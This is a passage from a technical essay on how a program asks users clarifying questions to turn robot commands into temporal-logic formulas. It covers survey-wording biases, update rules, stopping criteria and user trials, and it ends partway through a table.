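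Words with strong associations can also mislead, and their effect depends on the audience. Schuman and Presser found that adding the word "freedom" to a question made Americans more willing to allow a speech against religion. The University of Mannheim's *New publication* reports a retest with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. The effect appeared again in the United States but in only some of the other countries. "Should the robot follow security procedure and keep hold of its badge?" is loaded in this way because few people would say "no" to following procedure. A neutral version mentions only the badge and the lab.

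### Readings left off the list

Suppose the program offers only B and C by asking, "Should the robot just stay out, or get the badge and go in?" A user who meant A or D has to choose the closer option or object to the question, and survey evidence suggests that few will object.

Kalton and Schuman also report another experiment by Schuman and Presser, which asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a list of five answers, and others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words were not on the list, such as pleasant work or good working conditions, yet 99% of the answers from people given the list were one of the five. The list also made some answers much more popular. "The work is important and gives a feeling of accomplishment" got 59.1% of the choices, but only 21.3% of people gave a comparable answer unprompted. Even after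 the researchers rewrote the list to include what people had volunteered, it covered only 58% of the answers people gave in their own words.

Similarly, a user choosing between formulas may pick an option they didn't have in mind before seeing it. For example, they may choose "get the badge and go in" because it sounds like a complete errand. The comparison with asking why someone likes a job isn't exact, because there are countless possible reasons, whereas the logical difference between two formulas is fixed. A program can prove that its options cover every possibility for that difference, but not that they cover everything the user might mean, so the list should still include "none of these".

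### The order of options and questions

An option's position matters less than whether it is offered at all. Kalton and Schuman found a slight tendency to favour the first option in written lists. When options were read aloud, some experiments showed a preference for the last one, many showed almost no effect, and Kalton's own showed a gain of around two percentage points for the first. So a robot that speaks its questions can't rely on a simple rule about which position is safest.

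A series of yes/no questions about a number can have a much larger effect. In an experiment on family income, some people were asked whether theirs was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said "no". Others started at $25,000 and went down until they said "yes". In the first group, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. People generally have a rough idea of their income, so vague opinions probably don't explain the difference. People may have stayed close to the starting figure, or given whichever answer would end the questions.

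A program does something similar when it has to find a time limit. With the docking limits of 1 to 16 seconds, a program that asks "Would 15 seconds be soon enough? Would 14?" could end up with a different limit from one that starts at 2. Starting in the middle needs fewer questions, but it may still pull the answer towards the starting figure. Asking "How many seconds may it take?" avoids suggesting any number. The program can then check the reply with one run that docks just before the limit and one that docks just after it.

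Earlier questions can also change how people understand later ones. In an experiment in the same review, 34% of respondents said that driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% said so when a question about younger drivers came first, perhaps because some people then took the general question to be about other drivers. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2020) tested two classic order effects with 25,640 people in 12 countries. The effects appeared wherever the conditions the researchers considered necessary were met, and education made no difference to their strength. One effect also appeared in some countries where its condition was not met, so its usual explanation may be wrong.

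The lab questions carry the same risk. If "Must the robot get the badge?" comes right after a question about a robot that never goes into the lab, the user may think it covers only the cases where the robot does go in. Someone who meant B is then even more likely to answer "yes" by mistake. Repeating the full situation in every question prevents this, even if it sounds a little clumsy.

### Everyday words with technical meanings

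The question "Must the robot stay out of the lab until it has the badge?" can't separate any of the four lab candidates, because they all imply B and so every user should answer "yes". The candidates differ in what else they require, and the word "until" leaves that for the reader to interpret.

The word "or" can mislead a user about D. "Whenever in the lab, holding the badge" is logically equivalent to "always outside the lab or holding the badge", and a program that simplifies formulas might produce the second version. The logical "or" allows both parts to be true, but in everyday English "or" often suggests that only one is. Under that reading, the robot may not carry the badge in the corridor. A user who meant D would then reject the second version, even though it was meant to express D.

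Suppose the command also says that the robot should have the badge "within ten minutes". The STL formula F[0,10] badge, with time in minutes, may differ from what the user means in two ways. Its ten minutes begin at the start of the run, but the user may be counting from the robot's arrival at the front desk. It is also satisfied if the robot holds the badge for just a moment and then drops it, but the user may expect the robot to still have the badge when the ten minutes are up. The program can ask about each difference separately, for example "If the robot picks up the badge after three minutes and puts it down after four, has it done what you asked?"

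To prevent this, a developer can compile a list of risky words once. The program then replaces any listed word in a generated question with a description of what happens. The round-trip check catches some of these words, but only if the translating models disagree about their meaning in the way that users do.

### What is allowed and what the user would like

A user who meant B watches t1, in which the robot waits in the corridor and never takes the badge. The instruction doesn't forbid this, but the user says "no" because the robot gets nothing done. The program then removes B, the formula the user meant, along with D, because both accept t1.

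After the user says "no" to t1, the program shows t2, in which the robot gets the badge but doesn't go into the lab. The user finds this no more useful than t1 and says "no" again, which leaves only C. The program then trains the robot to fetch a badge and visit the lab, although the user only wanted to forbid something.

The same two answers are dangerous when they come from a security officer who meant D, because C accepts t3, in which the robot puts the badge down and goes in without it. The officer would have rejected t3 at once, but the program never showed it because the first two answers seemed to settle which formula was meant.

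Suppose the four candidates are equally likely, and 30% of the people who meant B or D reject t1 because it is unhelpful. Out of 100 users, 50 say "no" because they meant A or C, and 15 say "no" although they meant B or D. So after a "no", there is a 23% chance that the program has removed the intended formula. The information from the question falls from 1 bit to 0.49 bits. Asking again won't help much, because a person who is rating usefulness will do so the second time too. A "yes" remains reliable, since people who meant A or C have no similar reason to accept a robot that does nothing.

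The 30% is invented, and no study seems to have measured the real figure for temporal formulas. That figure probably depends on the command. People who say "Don't go near the stairs" know they are only forbidding something, while "Don't enter the lab until you have the badge" makes people picture a robot on its way to the lab.

Even when the question is "Would this be all right?", people can take "all right" to mean "good enough for me". Asking "Did the robot break your rule?" leads to the opposite error. Someone who meant A may answer "no" because the robot failed to fetch the badge but broke no rule, and the program will then wrongly remove A. Giving the robot an excuse, such as a front desk that has run out of badges, has a similar effect, because the user may forgive a failure that the formula doesn't allow.

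A safer question separates the two judgements. The program could say, "Suppose this is the only instruction you have given. How did the robot do?" and offer four replies to t1:

| Reply | What it means for the candidates |
|---|---|
| It did everything I asked | Keeps B and D |
| It did everything I asked, but I would have liked it to do more | Keeps B and D, and records a preference |
| It left out something I asked for | Keeps A and C |
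| It did something I told it not to do | Fits no candidate, so the user may have misread the scene |

The second reply lets users express disappointment without changing the formula. The program can store the preference separately, for instance as a small bonus for visiting the lab, so a robot that stays out still satisfies its task.

The program can also check beforehand how a user is judging scenes. A practice question might give the command "Don't go near the stairs" and show a robot that stays parked in the hall. The robot has clearly obeyed, so a user who rejects this scene is probably rating how useful it was instead, and the program can explain the difference before asking about the lab. Neither the four replies nor the practice question has been tested with users.

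### When a question implies permission

A question can also affect what the user thinks is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied this with 58 people recruited online. Participants first watched a video that established two computers as important laboratory equipment. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock one over and whether they thought the robot would consider it permissible. Next, one group watched a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether it should inspect the left one or the right one. The other group watched a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked which one to knock over.

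Participants then gave the same two ratings again. Compared with the first group, those who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over moved towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation on both ratings. The Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's view and 310 for the participants' own, so the data were more than 300 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. But the person's command also differed between the groups, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that hearing someone ask for a computer to be knocked over could have caused the change by itself.

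In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022), all 80 participants saw a person tell a robot to steal "the cash box". For half of them, the robot asked whether the person meant the green or the red one. For the others, it answered that it could steal neither, because stealing is forbidden. Those who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, and were much more likely to think the robot would consider it wrong. The command was the same for everyone, so the robot's reply must have caused the difference. However, participants gave no ratings beforehand, so it is unclear whether the question weakened their objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

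Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the linguistic principle that cooperative speakers ask only for information they need. A robot that would refuse to steal either box doesn't need to know which one the person means, so asking implies that it would steal at least one of them.

The question about t3 could have a similar effect. If a robot asks whether it may go into the lab without its badge, the user may assume that the building allows this and answer more leniently. A wrong "yes" would remove D, the most serious mistake in the lab example. But the evidence for this effect is indirect. Participants watched other people's conversations and rated theft and property damage; they didn't answer the robot's question themselves. The robot's question also took the improper act as settled and asked only which object to use, while the question about t3 asks whether the act is allowed. Jackson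 and Williams suggest testing questions such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" as a way to draw attention to a norm.

One remedy is for the robot to check every reading of an instruction before asking anything. It simulates each one and sets aside those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it announces its assumption and starts. For example, if it is told to get "the vase" and there are two, a plastic one and one too fragile to touch, it fetches the plastic one. If none remain, it explains why it can't comply.

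For formulas, the program should apply known rules to behaviours rather than discard whole candidates. Suppose the building already forbids entering the lab without holding a badge. The program adds D to every candidate, which makes B and D the same formula because D implies B. It then has no reason to ask about t3, but it still has to ask whether the robot must fetch the badge and whether it must enter the lab. If a rule leaves only one candidate, the program should usually confirm it with the user before using it. Jackson and Williams considered asking for confirmation but thought it would slow down people with ordinary requests. That objection is fair when the robot is fetching a vase, but a wrong formula can waste a whole training run.

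### Checks a program can run

The simplest protection is to withhold the translator's ranking from the component that writes the question. A language model given the ranking may word the question so that the top candidate sounds natural. Giving it the candidates in random order and without probabilities keeps the ranking from affecting its wording.

A program can detect acquiescence by asking a mirrored question. Once the user has said that the robot needn't go into the lab, the program could ask these two questions, with others in between:

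- If the robot never goes into the lab, may it leave the badge at the desk?
- If the robot never goes into the lab, must it get the badge?

Someone who meant B or D should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who meant A should answer "no" and then "yes". Two "yes" answers suggest a habit of agreeing or a misread question, so the program shouldn't eliminate any candidate based on them. The mirrored version should be a positive sentence, because people make more mistakes with negations. Asking both versions doubles the number of questions, so it makes sense only for differences that matter.

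With many users, a developer can measure the habit by giving each user one of the two versions at random. Let p be the share of users whose true answer to the first version is "yes", and a the share who say "yes" to anything. The expected proportions of "yes" answers are p + a(1 − p) for the first version and (1 − p) + ap for the second. They add up to 1 + a, so a is the sum minus 1. For Schuman and Presser's statements about crime, if everyone had answered either "agree" or "disagree", 59.6% would have agreed with one and 56.8% with the other. The acquiescence rate is therefore 16.4%, and an estimated 52% or so really thought individuals were more to blame. The method assumes that the habit is equally strong for both versions.

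Shuffling the options doesn't make careless users more accurate, but it stops their answers from repeating the translator's guess. Suppose the translator's first choice is right 80% of the time, the question has four options, and 5% of users pick the top one without reading. If the translator's first choice is always on top, those users pick a wrong formula 20% of the time, which affects 1% of all users. With a random order, they are wrong 75% of the time, which affects 3.75%. However, a careless answer will then often contradict the program's estimate and give it a reason to ask again, whereas with the fixed order the program counts the same guess twice, as its own estimate and as the user's confirmation. Shuffling also lets the developer see how many users pick the top option more often than chance would predict. Options with a natural order, such as time limits, should appear in either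 ascending or descending order, since a scrambled list would be harder to read.

For scenes, the program can search for a second scene that differs from the first in only one value at one moment. Written out, t3 is "nothing, *badge*, nothing, *lab*". Adding *badge* to the last moment gives a run in which the robot puts the badge down, picks it up again and goes in holding it. All four candidates accept this run. If the user accepts it and rejects t3, the missing badge is the likely reason. If the user rejects both, they object to something else, perhaps the robot leaving a badge lying around, and the program shouldn't use the answer to t3 as evidence for D.

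Finally, a second reader, either a person or a language model, can check the wording for bias by seeing only the question and its options and guessing which answer the system favours. If 15 or more of 20 independent readers guess correctly on a yes/no question, the wording probably hints at the favoured answer, because this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Twenty replies from one language model don't count as independent, since they share the same biases.

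Readers may also guess the system's favourite formula from general knowledge, for example because robots usually fetch things for a reason. To rule this out, a developer can have the system write the question twice, once after telling it that A is the favourite and once after telling it that B is. Readers then try to tell which version is which. If they can, the system's preference is affecting its wording. This test can't detect a fault that both versions share, such as using "or" in its logical sense.

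A reader who knows what to look for can catch some of those shared faults. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) takes this approach to interviews about what software should do. In one experiment, GPT-4o checks interviewers' questions for common mistakes. In another, GPT-4o and human analysts write questions after being told which mistake to avoid. For formulas, the list of mistakes could be the faults in the table of misleading questions, with the repaired versions as examples. The checking model needs to see the candidate formulas, because it can't detect a missing reading or an unjustified assumption from a question's wording alone.

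## Acting on the answer: updating, stopping and noticing that no candidate fits

Even well-worded questions get some wrong answers. The harm from these depends on how the program uses each answer to update its list of candidates.

### Three update rules

The simplest rule is to remove every candidate that contradicts the user's answer, as LtlTalk, TiCoder and Socrates do. This is enough if users never make mistakes, but a single wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula.

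A more forgiving rule counts votes for and against each candidate and drops one only after repeated votes against it, as PICK does.

Bayes' rule drops nothing. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that someone who meant that candidate would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(i | answer) = P(answer | i) · P(i) / Σⱼ P(answer | j) · P(j).

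If a share e of answers are wrong, P(answer | i) is 1 − e when the answer agrees with candidate i and e when it doesn't.

Suppose the four lab formulas are equally likely and 10% of answers are wrong. The user says "yes" to t1, in which the robot neither gets the badge nor enters the lab. B and D accept t1, so each scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, while A and C each score 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Dividing each score by their total, 0.5, gives B and D a probability of 0.45 each and A and C 0.05 each. The program then asks about t3, in which the robot puts its badge down before going in, and the user says "yes" again.

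| Candidate | Striking out | Votes for / against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | removed after t1 | 1 / 1 | 0.08 |
| B | remains | 2 / 0 | 0.75 |
| C | removed after t1 | 1 / 1 | 0.08 |
| D | removed after t3 | 1 / 1 | 0.08 |

All three rules favour B. If the user meant A but misjudged t1, striking out has already eliminated A, while the other two rules can still recover it.

A formula chosen after two such answers is the intended one 81% of the time, as calculated earlier. Bayes' rule doesn't improve on this figure, but it shows when to be careful. "Yes" to both questions leaves B at 75%, whereas "yes" to t1 and "no" to t3 would put D at 88%, because D is the only candidate that rejects t3.

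The program has to start with an assumed error rate because it has no answers to estimate one from. For their database system APEL, Zhong and colleagues assumed that people would answer correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise pick an option at random. People were right 72% of the time. The researchers later fitted a separate error rate for each person and subject area without using the correct answers. Their model rated people as more reliable if they tended to agree with the other participants and with Codex, the language model that had proposed the queries. A robot with one user can compare that user only with the translator, so the same method would give a low reliability rating to a user who keeps correcting the translator.

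Bayes' rule can also handle errors that go mostly one way. In the earlier example, where 30% of people who meant B or D reject t1 as unhelpful, B and D each keep a probability of 0.12 after a "no". Striking out would remove both, and a vote count would treat this doubtful "no" like any other.

### Asking more than once

The program can ask each question up to three times, stopping once two answers agree, and take the majority answer. At a 10% error rate, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, and for two questions both majorities are right 94.5% of the time. This takes about 4.4 answers on average instead of 2.

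*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this strategy in general and finds that repetition lengthens the series of questions by only a logarithmic factor. The analysis assumes that the answers to a repeated question are independent. That is reasonable for a noisy sensor, but a person who thinks the robot in t1 is about to fetch the badge will probably think so all three times.

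If half of the errors are misreadings that persist through every repeat and the other half are independent slips, two majorities of three are both right 89% of the time. If every error is a persistent misreading, repetition leaves the figure at 81%. After three "yes" answers to t1, Bayes' rule with all errors treated as independent gives odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the candidates that accept t1, but if half of the errors persist, the correct odds are about 16 to 1.

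It is better to ask about the same difference in another form, for example by showing a scene first and asking a verbal question later. Changing the trace isn't always enough. If a robot waits outside for two moments in one trace and three in another, a user will see the same scene twice.

### Why PICK waits for a second vote

When a user accepts a scenario in PICK, every candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour and every other candidate gets a vote against. When the user rejects a scenario, the candidates that allow it get a vote against, and the rest get no vote. PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it. It selects the last remaining candidate only if that candidate has enough votes in favour, which is one by default and four in the user studies.

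Prasad and colleagues don't count a rejection as support, because otherwise a candidate could win just by being the last one left. In the lab example, "no" to t1 rules out B and D, and "no" to t2, in which the robot gets the badge but stays outside, rules out A. That leaves C, but the user hasn't approved anything yet. They may have meant C, or it may be that no candidate fits and they would have rejected every scene. PICK would have to show a run that C accepts, such as the robot getting the badge and going in with it, and get a "yes" before choosing C.

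The threshold was originally one vote. In early trials with regular expressions, large shares of participants eliminated every candidate, so the team raised the threshold to two. Prasad and colleagues report that these shares then dropped by 27% on average (range 4% to 52%), but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative decrease. The trials had only ten participants at a time, and the team also revised its instructions, problems and software between rounds, so the new threshold may not account for the whole drop.

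Two votes protect against one mistake in total rather than one per question, because every wrong answer counts against the intended formula. Suppose the program settles the t1 difference first, using as many fresh scenes as it needs, and then settles the remaining difference. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the intended formula survives 93.3% of the time, slightly less often than with a separate majority vote for each question.

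A threshold of two also fails when there is only one scenario to ask about. For example, the regular expressions a\* and a+ differ only on the empty string, so no second vote is possible. In such cases, PICK lowers the threshold to the number of distinguishing scenarios that exist.

### Searching all formulas up to a given size

These rules can only choose from the candidates they are given. The learner that Roy and Huang present in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* avoids a short list by starting from every LTLf formula up to a size limit. It works as follows:

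1. The user labels some initial traces as acceptable or not. The experiments used ten.
2. The learner generates all formulas within the size limit and keeps those that agree with every label. There can be millions.
3. It takes a smallest remaining formula as its hypothesis and compares it with a rival from the same set. If no trace distinguishes the two, it discards the rival without asking anything.
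4. Otherwise, the user labels a distinguishing trace. The learner removes every formula that contradicts the label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis.

The learner gets its plain-language hints by asking what kind of problem there is and, if the user says "yes" to one, following up.

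| First question | Follow-up | Example of a formula it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything happen that shouldn't? | Which event, and when? | G ¬p |
| Is something required missing? | Which event, and when must it happen? | G(p → F q) |
| Do events happen in the wrong order? | Which events, and what is the right order? | F(p ∧ F q) |
| Is a task unfinished? | Which task, and what would complete it? | F G p |
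| Does something happen too often or too rarely? | Which event, and how should that change? | G F p |

In the earlier example with the delivery robot, the intended formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The user's hint, G(pickup → F deliver), is true of every acceptable run but also allows a second pickup before the delivery. The learner has to rule that out using labels. At one point it shows the user two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user's "no" refutes the hypothesis. The hint saves four of the 20 labels.

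Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 intended formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in simulated environments. When it compared all rival formulas, it found a correct one in all 180 runs without hints, although some searches covered up to 5.1 million formulas. Beyond the initial traces, it needed an average of 2.5 labels in the environments and 6.2 with arbitrary traces.

In the experiments, hints saved few labels when used safely. The learner can use a hint to rank rival formulas without excluding any, or to prune the search by considering only formulas that fit the hint, as long as any of them agree with the labels. Ranking is safe even with wrong hints, but it reduced the average number of labels in the environments only from 12.5 to 12.4. Pruning reduced it to 10.5, the 16% saving mentioned earlier, but with wrong hints it succeeded in only 54–74% of runs, depending on the setting.

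A simulated teacher gave every label by checking the trace against the intended formula, so no label was wrong. Mistakes by real users would be a problem for this learner because it strikes out formulas after a single contradiction. The chance that all 16 labels in a typical run are right is only about 18% at a 10% error rate, and about 72% even at a 2% error rate. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with people to future work.

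### What labelled traces cannot settle

The guarantee that this learner finds the intended formula depends on its size limit. Without a limit, infinitely many formulas can fit any finite number of labelled traces, even if every label is right.

If F p means "get the badge at some point", a rival formula might require the badge within the first n moments. No finite set of runs rules out every rival of this kind. A run in which the badge comes later separates the two formulas, but the program can always choose an n greater than the length of the longest run the user has judged, and the formulas then agree on all the judged runs.

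Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, work out how common this problem is. For each choice of operators, they ask whether every formula can be distinguished from all others built with the same operators by a finite set of labelled finite traces. With two or more atomic propositions, some formulas can't be if the operators include U, or if they include a temporal operator and all the Boolean connectives. This is true even with only F and ∧. For example, F(p ∧ q) requires p and q at the same moment, and finitely many traces can't separate it from every formula that lets p and q alternate some number of times, such as F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ F q))).

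This is consistent with the lab example, where three traces are enough to identify the right formula, but only among the four considered. It is also consistent with Roy and Huang's result, because there are finitely many formulas up to a given size, and expressing "within the first n moments" takes a longer formula as n grows.

It also helps if the learner goes through all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits the labels. Every LTL formula then has a finite set of traces that leads the learner to it and keeps it there, whatever further correct labels it receives. The choice of F p over "within the first thousand moments" depends on both this order and the user's answers. That is usually sensible, but a user with a deadline in mind may never see a run that would reveal that deadline.

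Ten Cate and colleagues also consider schematic examples, patterns that stand for infinitely many traces. One such pattern is "any number of moments without the badge, then the badge". Showing a user a schematic example is close to asking a verbal question, in this case "Is it all right however long the robot takes to get the badge?" If the user accepts every run of this form, that rules out all the deadlines at once. Schematic examples can single out any formula built from ∧, ∨ and an "eventually" that starts from the next moment. The researchers believe this doesn't extend to all of LTL, but they haven't proved it.

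### When to stop asking

Most of the systems stop when one formula is left or when one is probable enough. APEL stops when a candidate's probability passes 0.9, when it can't find a suitable next question, or after three questions. In the lab example, with equal priors and a 10% error rate, reaching 0.9 takes at least four answers for B (two about each difference) and three for D.

A threshold on the probability doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. After "yes" to t1, "yes" to t3 and "yes" to another scene like t1, B has a probability of 0.88 and D still has 0.10. With the earlier losses of 100 for missing D and 1 for any other mistake, training the robot on B now has an expected loss of 9.8. One more "yes" to a scene like t3 reduces it to 1.2. The program should therefore compare the expected loss with the burden of asking another question.

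A stopping rule based on probability also depends on the priors. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a system that learns Python functions from examples and stops when one group of equivalent programs has a probability above one half. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with error-free answers and exact probabilities, the system returns a wrong group only if that group had a higher prior than the right one and fits every answer so far. In their experiments, between 34% and 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, depending on the model, because the language models gave too much probability to the programs they ranked highest. These models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, but the lab example shows the same risk. If the translator gives A a prior of 0.85, this rule stops before asking anything.

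With a short list of candidates, the program can avoid the problem by testing every difference that matters before it stops. Stopping early saves little even with a long list. When Roy and Huang's learner stopped after failing to distinguish its hypothesis from three rivals, it found a correct formula in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments, depending on the order of the rivals. When it compared its hypothesis with every rival, it succeeded in all 80 runs and needed 1.8 to 3.8 more labels on average.

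The program may also not need to settle on one formula. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a learner that keeps probabilities for several LTL formulas, updates them from a teacher's demonstrations and judgements, and plans the robot's behaviour to satisfy the whole set as well as possible. Getting the badge and entering the lab with it satisfies all four lab formulas, so a robot trained to do this would satisfy the user whichever formula they meant. However, it would make a needless trip if the user only wanted to forbid something.

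### When the answers fit no candidate

In the earlier example, the user means A ∧ D, which isn't among the four candidates. They reject t1, accept t2 and reject t3. Each candidate contradicts at least one of these answers, so all four are struck out.

Prasad and colleagues list three possible causes when this happens in PICK: the user may have misclicked or misjudged a scenario, the language model may not have proposed a correct candidate, or the user may not have a clear idea of what they want. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because users can correct earlier answers, which may bring a candidate back. Some participants in the studies changed answers, though such changes were few.

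Bayes' rule alone can't show that no candidate fits, because the probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to 1. After the three answers above, A and D get 45% each, as if the user had made one mistake. Adding a fifth possibility, "none of these", fixes this. Suppose it starts at 10%, and that someone who means an unlisted formula is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to any question. Its probability rises to 24% after the three answers, and to 47% if the user also rejects one more scene like t1 and one more like t3. If the user had accepted t3, as someone who meant A would, the probability of "none of these" would have fallen to 6% after the three answers.

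When the user stands by their answers, the program needs new candidates. It can start by combining the old ones. Of all the formulas made by joining two of the lab candidates with ∧ or ∨, only A ∧ D fits the three answers. Trying these combinations takes almost no computation, though no study seems to have tested this approach for temporal formulas.

Otherwise the user has to rephrase the command. PICK keeps the old answers and automatically checks each new candidate against them. It also includes them in the new request to the language model, and if the model ignores them, the automatic check catches the error. Prasad and colleagues found this very valuable, because starting again was sometimes extremely frustrating. When too few of its current programs remain plausible, Chan and Cotterell's system also requests new ones, and it includes all the examples so far in the request. Even so, in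 13–49% of runs none of the programs it sampled fitted the examples. A tool that requests new candidates therefore needs a limit on its requests, after which it tells the user that it couldn't express the command.

If a mistaken old answer eliminated every candidate, it will count against the right formula again in the next round. If the new command introduces a new atomic proposition, such as whether a receptionist is present, the old scenes may not show whether it was true. The program should then show those scenes again with the missing detail added.

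### One last behaviour

A candidate can agree with all the user's answers and still be wrong in a part that the questions didn't test. If the program had asked only about t1 and t2, it would have ended up with A for the user who meant A ∧ D. Asking about one more scene before training can catch this kind of error.

Roy and Huang check the final formula on fresh random traces. If the user's labels match the formula on all P traces, then with confidence 1 − δ the two disagree on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such traces. For 60 traces and 95% confidence, this bound is 5%. With arbitrary traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas, but in the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135. The formulas that escaped even 300 tests disagreed with the intended one on no more than an estimated 0.2% of random runs. Such rare disagreements can still matter because a trained robot does not move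 at random. It may learn exactly the rare behaviour that the formula wrongly rewards.

It makes more sense to test the winning formula against close variants. The program can make small changes to the formula, such as replacing U with W or requiring a condition to hold throughout, and keep the variants that fit every answer so far. It then shows the user a run on which the winner and one of these variants disagree. For A, one such variant requires the robot to be holding the badge whenever it is in the lab. A accepts t3 and this variant rejects it, so the user's "no" shows that A is wrong before any training starts.

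When only one candidate is left, PICK can also show the user one scenario that the candidate accepts and one that it rejects. A user who says "yes" to everything would then contradict that candidate at least once.

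## Testing a question generator before relying on it

An answer error rate of 10% is an assumption until a developer measures it, because the real rate depends on the commands, the wording and the people who answer. Testing should start with automated checks, because there's no point in paying people to answer a question that can't distinguish between the candidate formulas.

### Checks that need no people

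The developer collects test commands and writes down the intended formula for each before running the generator. The candidates have to use the same atomic propositions as the intended formula. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, point out that an equivalence test is meaningless otherwise. A program then checks the following:

1. Every answer except "I'm not sure" removes at least one candidate, and every candidate survives at least one answer.
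2. The wording of each option, translated back into logic, matches the candidates it stands for.
3. Every scene is possible in the robot's world.
4. A simulated user who answers from the intended formula ends up with an equivalent formula. Each candidate takes a turn as the intended formula, and so does a formula that isn't on the list, which should lead to "none of these".
5. A command with one clear meaning produces no question.

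For logics where a solver can't complete the second check, *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) substitutes a language model's rating of how well a back-translation of the formula agrees with the original instruction. The method also translates the instruction repeatedly and measures the largest group of equivalent formulas. The size of this group shows how stable the translator is, but not whether it is right. A translator that always translates "until" as U gets a perfect stability score and never produces B.

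Fang and colleagues ran the fifth check on ClarifySTL with 50 unambiguous requirements. With GPT-4o, the system classified 48 as clear, generated no questions and gave two uncertain or invalid outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, it classified 42 as clear, generated two needless questions and gave six uncertain or invalid outputs.

Testers can also program the simulated user to give some wrong answers. If it answers wrongly 10% of the time, a program that strikes out candidates after two lab questions should match the 81% success rate calculated earlier. A clearly different rate points to a bug in the update rule.

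### Trials with people

The participants should resemble the intended users. For the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with Boolean logic, so even their crowdworkers knew more logic than many household robot owners would.

Each participant needs an intent before seeing any question, because otherwise no answer is right or wrong. The developer can supply it as a short story. For D, the story might be that a visitor borrowed a badge last month, left it at the door and walked in, so badges must now be worn inside the building at all times. The story shouldn't reuse the wording of the questions, or participants can just match the words.

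People may take less care with an assigned intent than with their own. To test the generator on real intents, an expert can interview some participants about their own commands a week before the trial and write the formulas then. But the interview will already have made these participants think about cases that an ordinary user would first meet in the questions.

The trial then measures four things, in this order.

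To show whether they understood a question, participants explain it in their own words after answering, or say which of two new scenes their answer would allow. Prasad and colleagues asked people to explain only the judgements that differed from the answer key. The participants' comments helped improve the pilot studies, but this approach misses people who gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

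**Answer error rate.** The developer compares each answer with the fixed intent and reports the errors separately for each intent. In the earlier example, where 30% of the people who mean B or D reject the waiting robot, the overall error rate is 15%, which hides that all the errors affect two of the four groups. In the ClarifySTL study, two people's answers about the same requirement led to the same formula 87.2% of the time. Such agreement can't replace the comparison with the fixed intent, because people who share a misreading also agree.

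The question count should include people who gave up or ended with no formula. Time is harder to measure online. Prasad and colleagues didn't report it because they couldn't tell whether participants were doing something else in between.

A program tests whether the final formula is equivalent to the intended one. If it isn't, the program also checks whether one implies the other, as Danso and colleagues do when they score translations. A result that is too loose, such as B for someone who meant D, is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict. The developer should compare the results with those of the translator's first formula for the same commands, because users' mistakes can make a dialogue less accurate than asking nothing.

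For some commands, the developer removes the intended formula from the candidates. The right outcome is then "none of these", but confused participants can reach it too. If 70% of participants reach that outcome when no candidate is right, and 40% reach it when one is, much of the apparent success comes from confusion, so the developer has to report both figures.

A developer can start from the study interfaces, anonymised answers and statistical analyses that Prasad and colleagues have published in a form others can run.

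### How many answers to collect

For a proportion p and a margin of error m, the number of independent answers needed at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m².

In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 answers. That is enough to tell a good question from a hopeless one. If 10% of the 96 answers are wrong, the margin is 6 points, so the true error rate could be from about 4% to 16%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points requires about 384 answers.

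These numbers apply separately to each result the developer wants to report. If 96 answers are spread evenly over four intents, each intent has 24 answers and a worst-case margin of 20 points.

Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because someone who misreads one question is likely to misread the next. If each person answers k questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With four questions each and ρ = 0.2, the developer needs 154 answers instead of 96, which takes 39 people. If each person gets all four right or all four wrong, ρ is 1 and the developer needs 96 people. The pooled LTL result for PICK, 84 right outcomes out of 150, comes from 50 people with three problems each. Treating the outcomes as independent gives a margin of error of about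 8 percentage points, and ρ = 0.2 would raise it to about 9.

Testing for rare but dangerous mistakes requires larger samples. Ruling out an error rate above 1% among people who mean D takes about 300 of them with no errors, by the bound given earlier for random test traces.

### What common scores miss

Researchers often score a generated question by its similarity to one that a person wrote, such as "Must the robot get the badge even if it never goes to the lab?" ROUGE measures the words or phrases that the two questions share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their words by meaning. Neither metric uses the candidate formulas.

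| Generated question | Word overlap (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|
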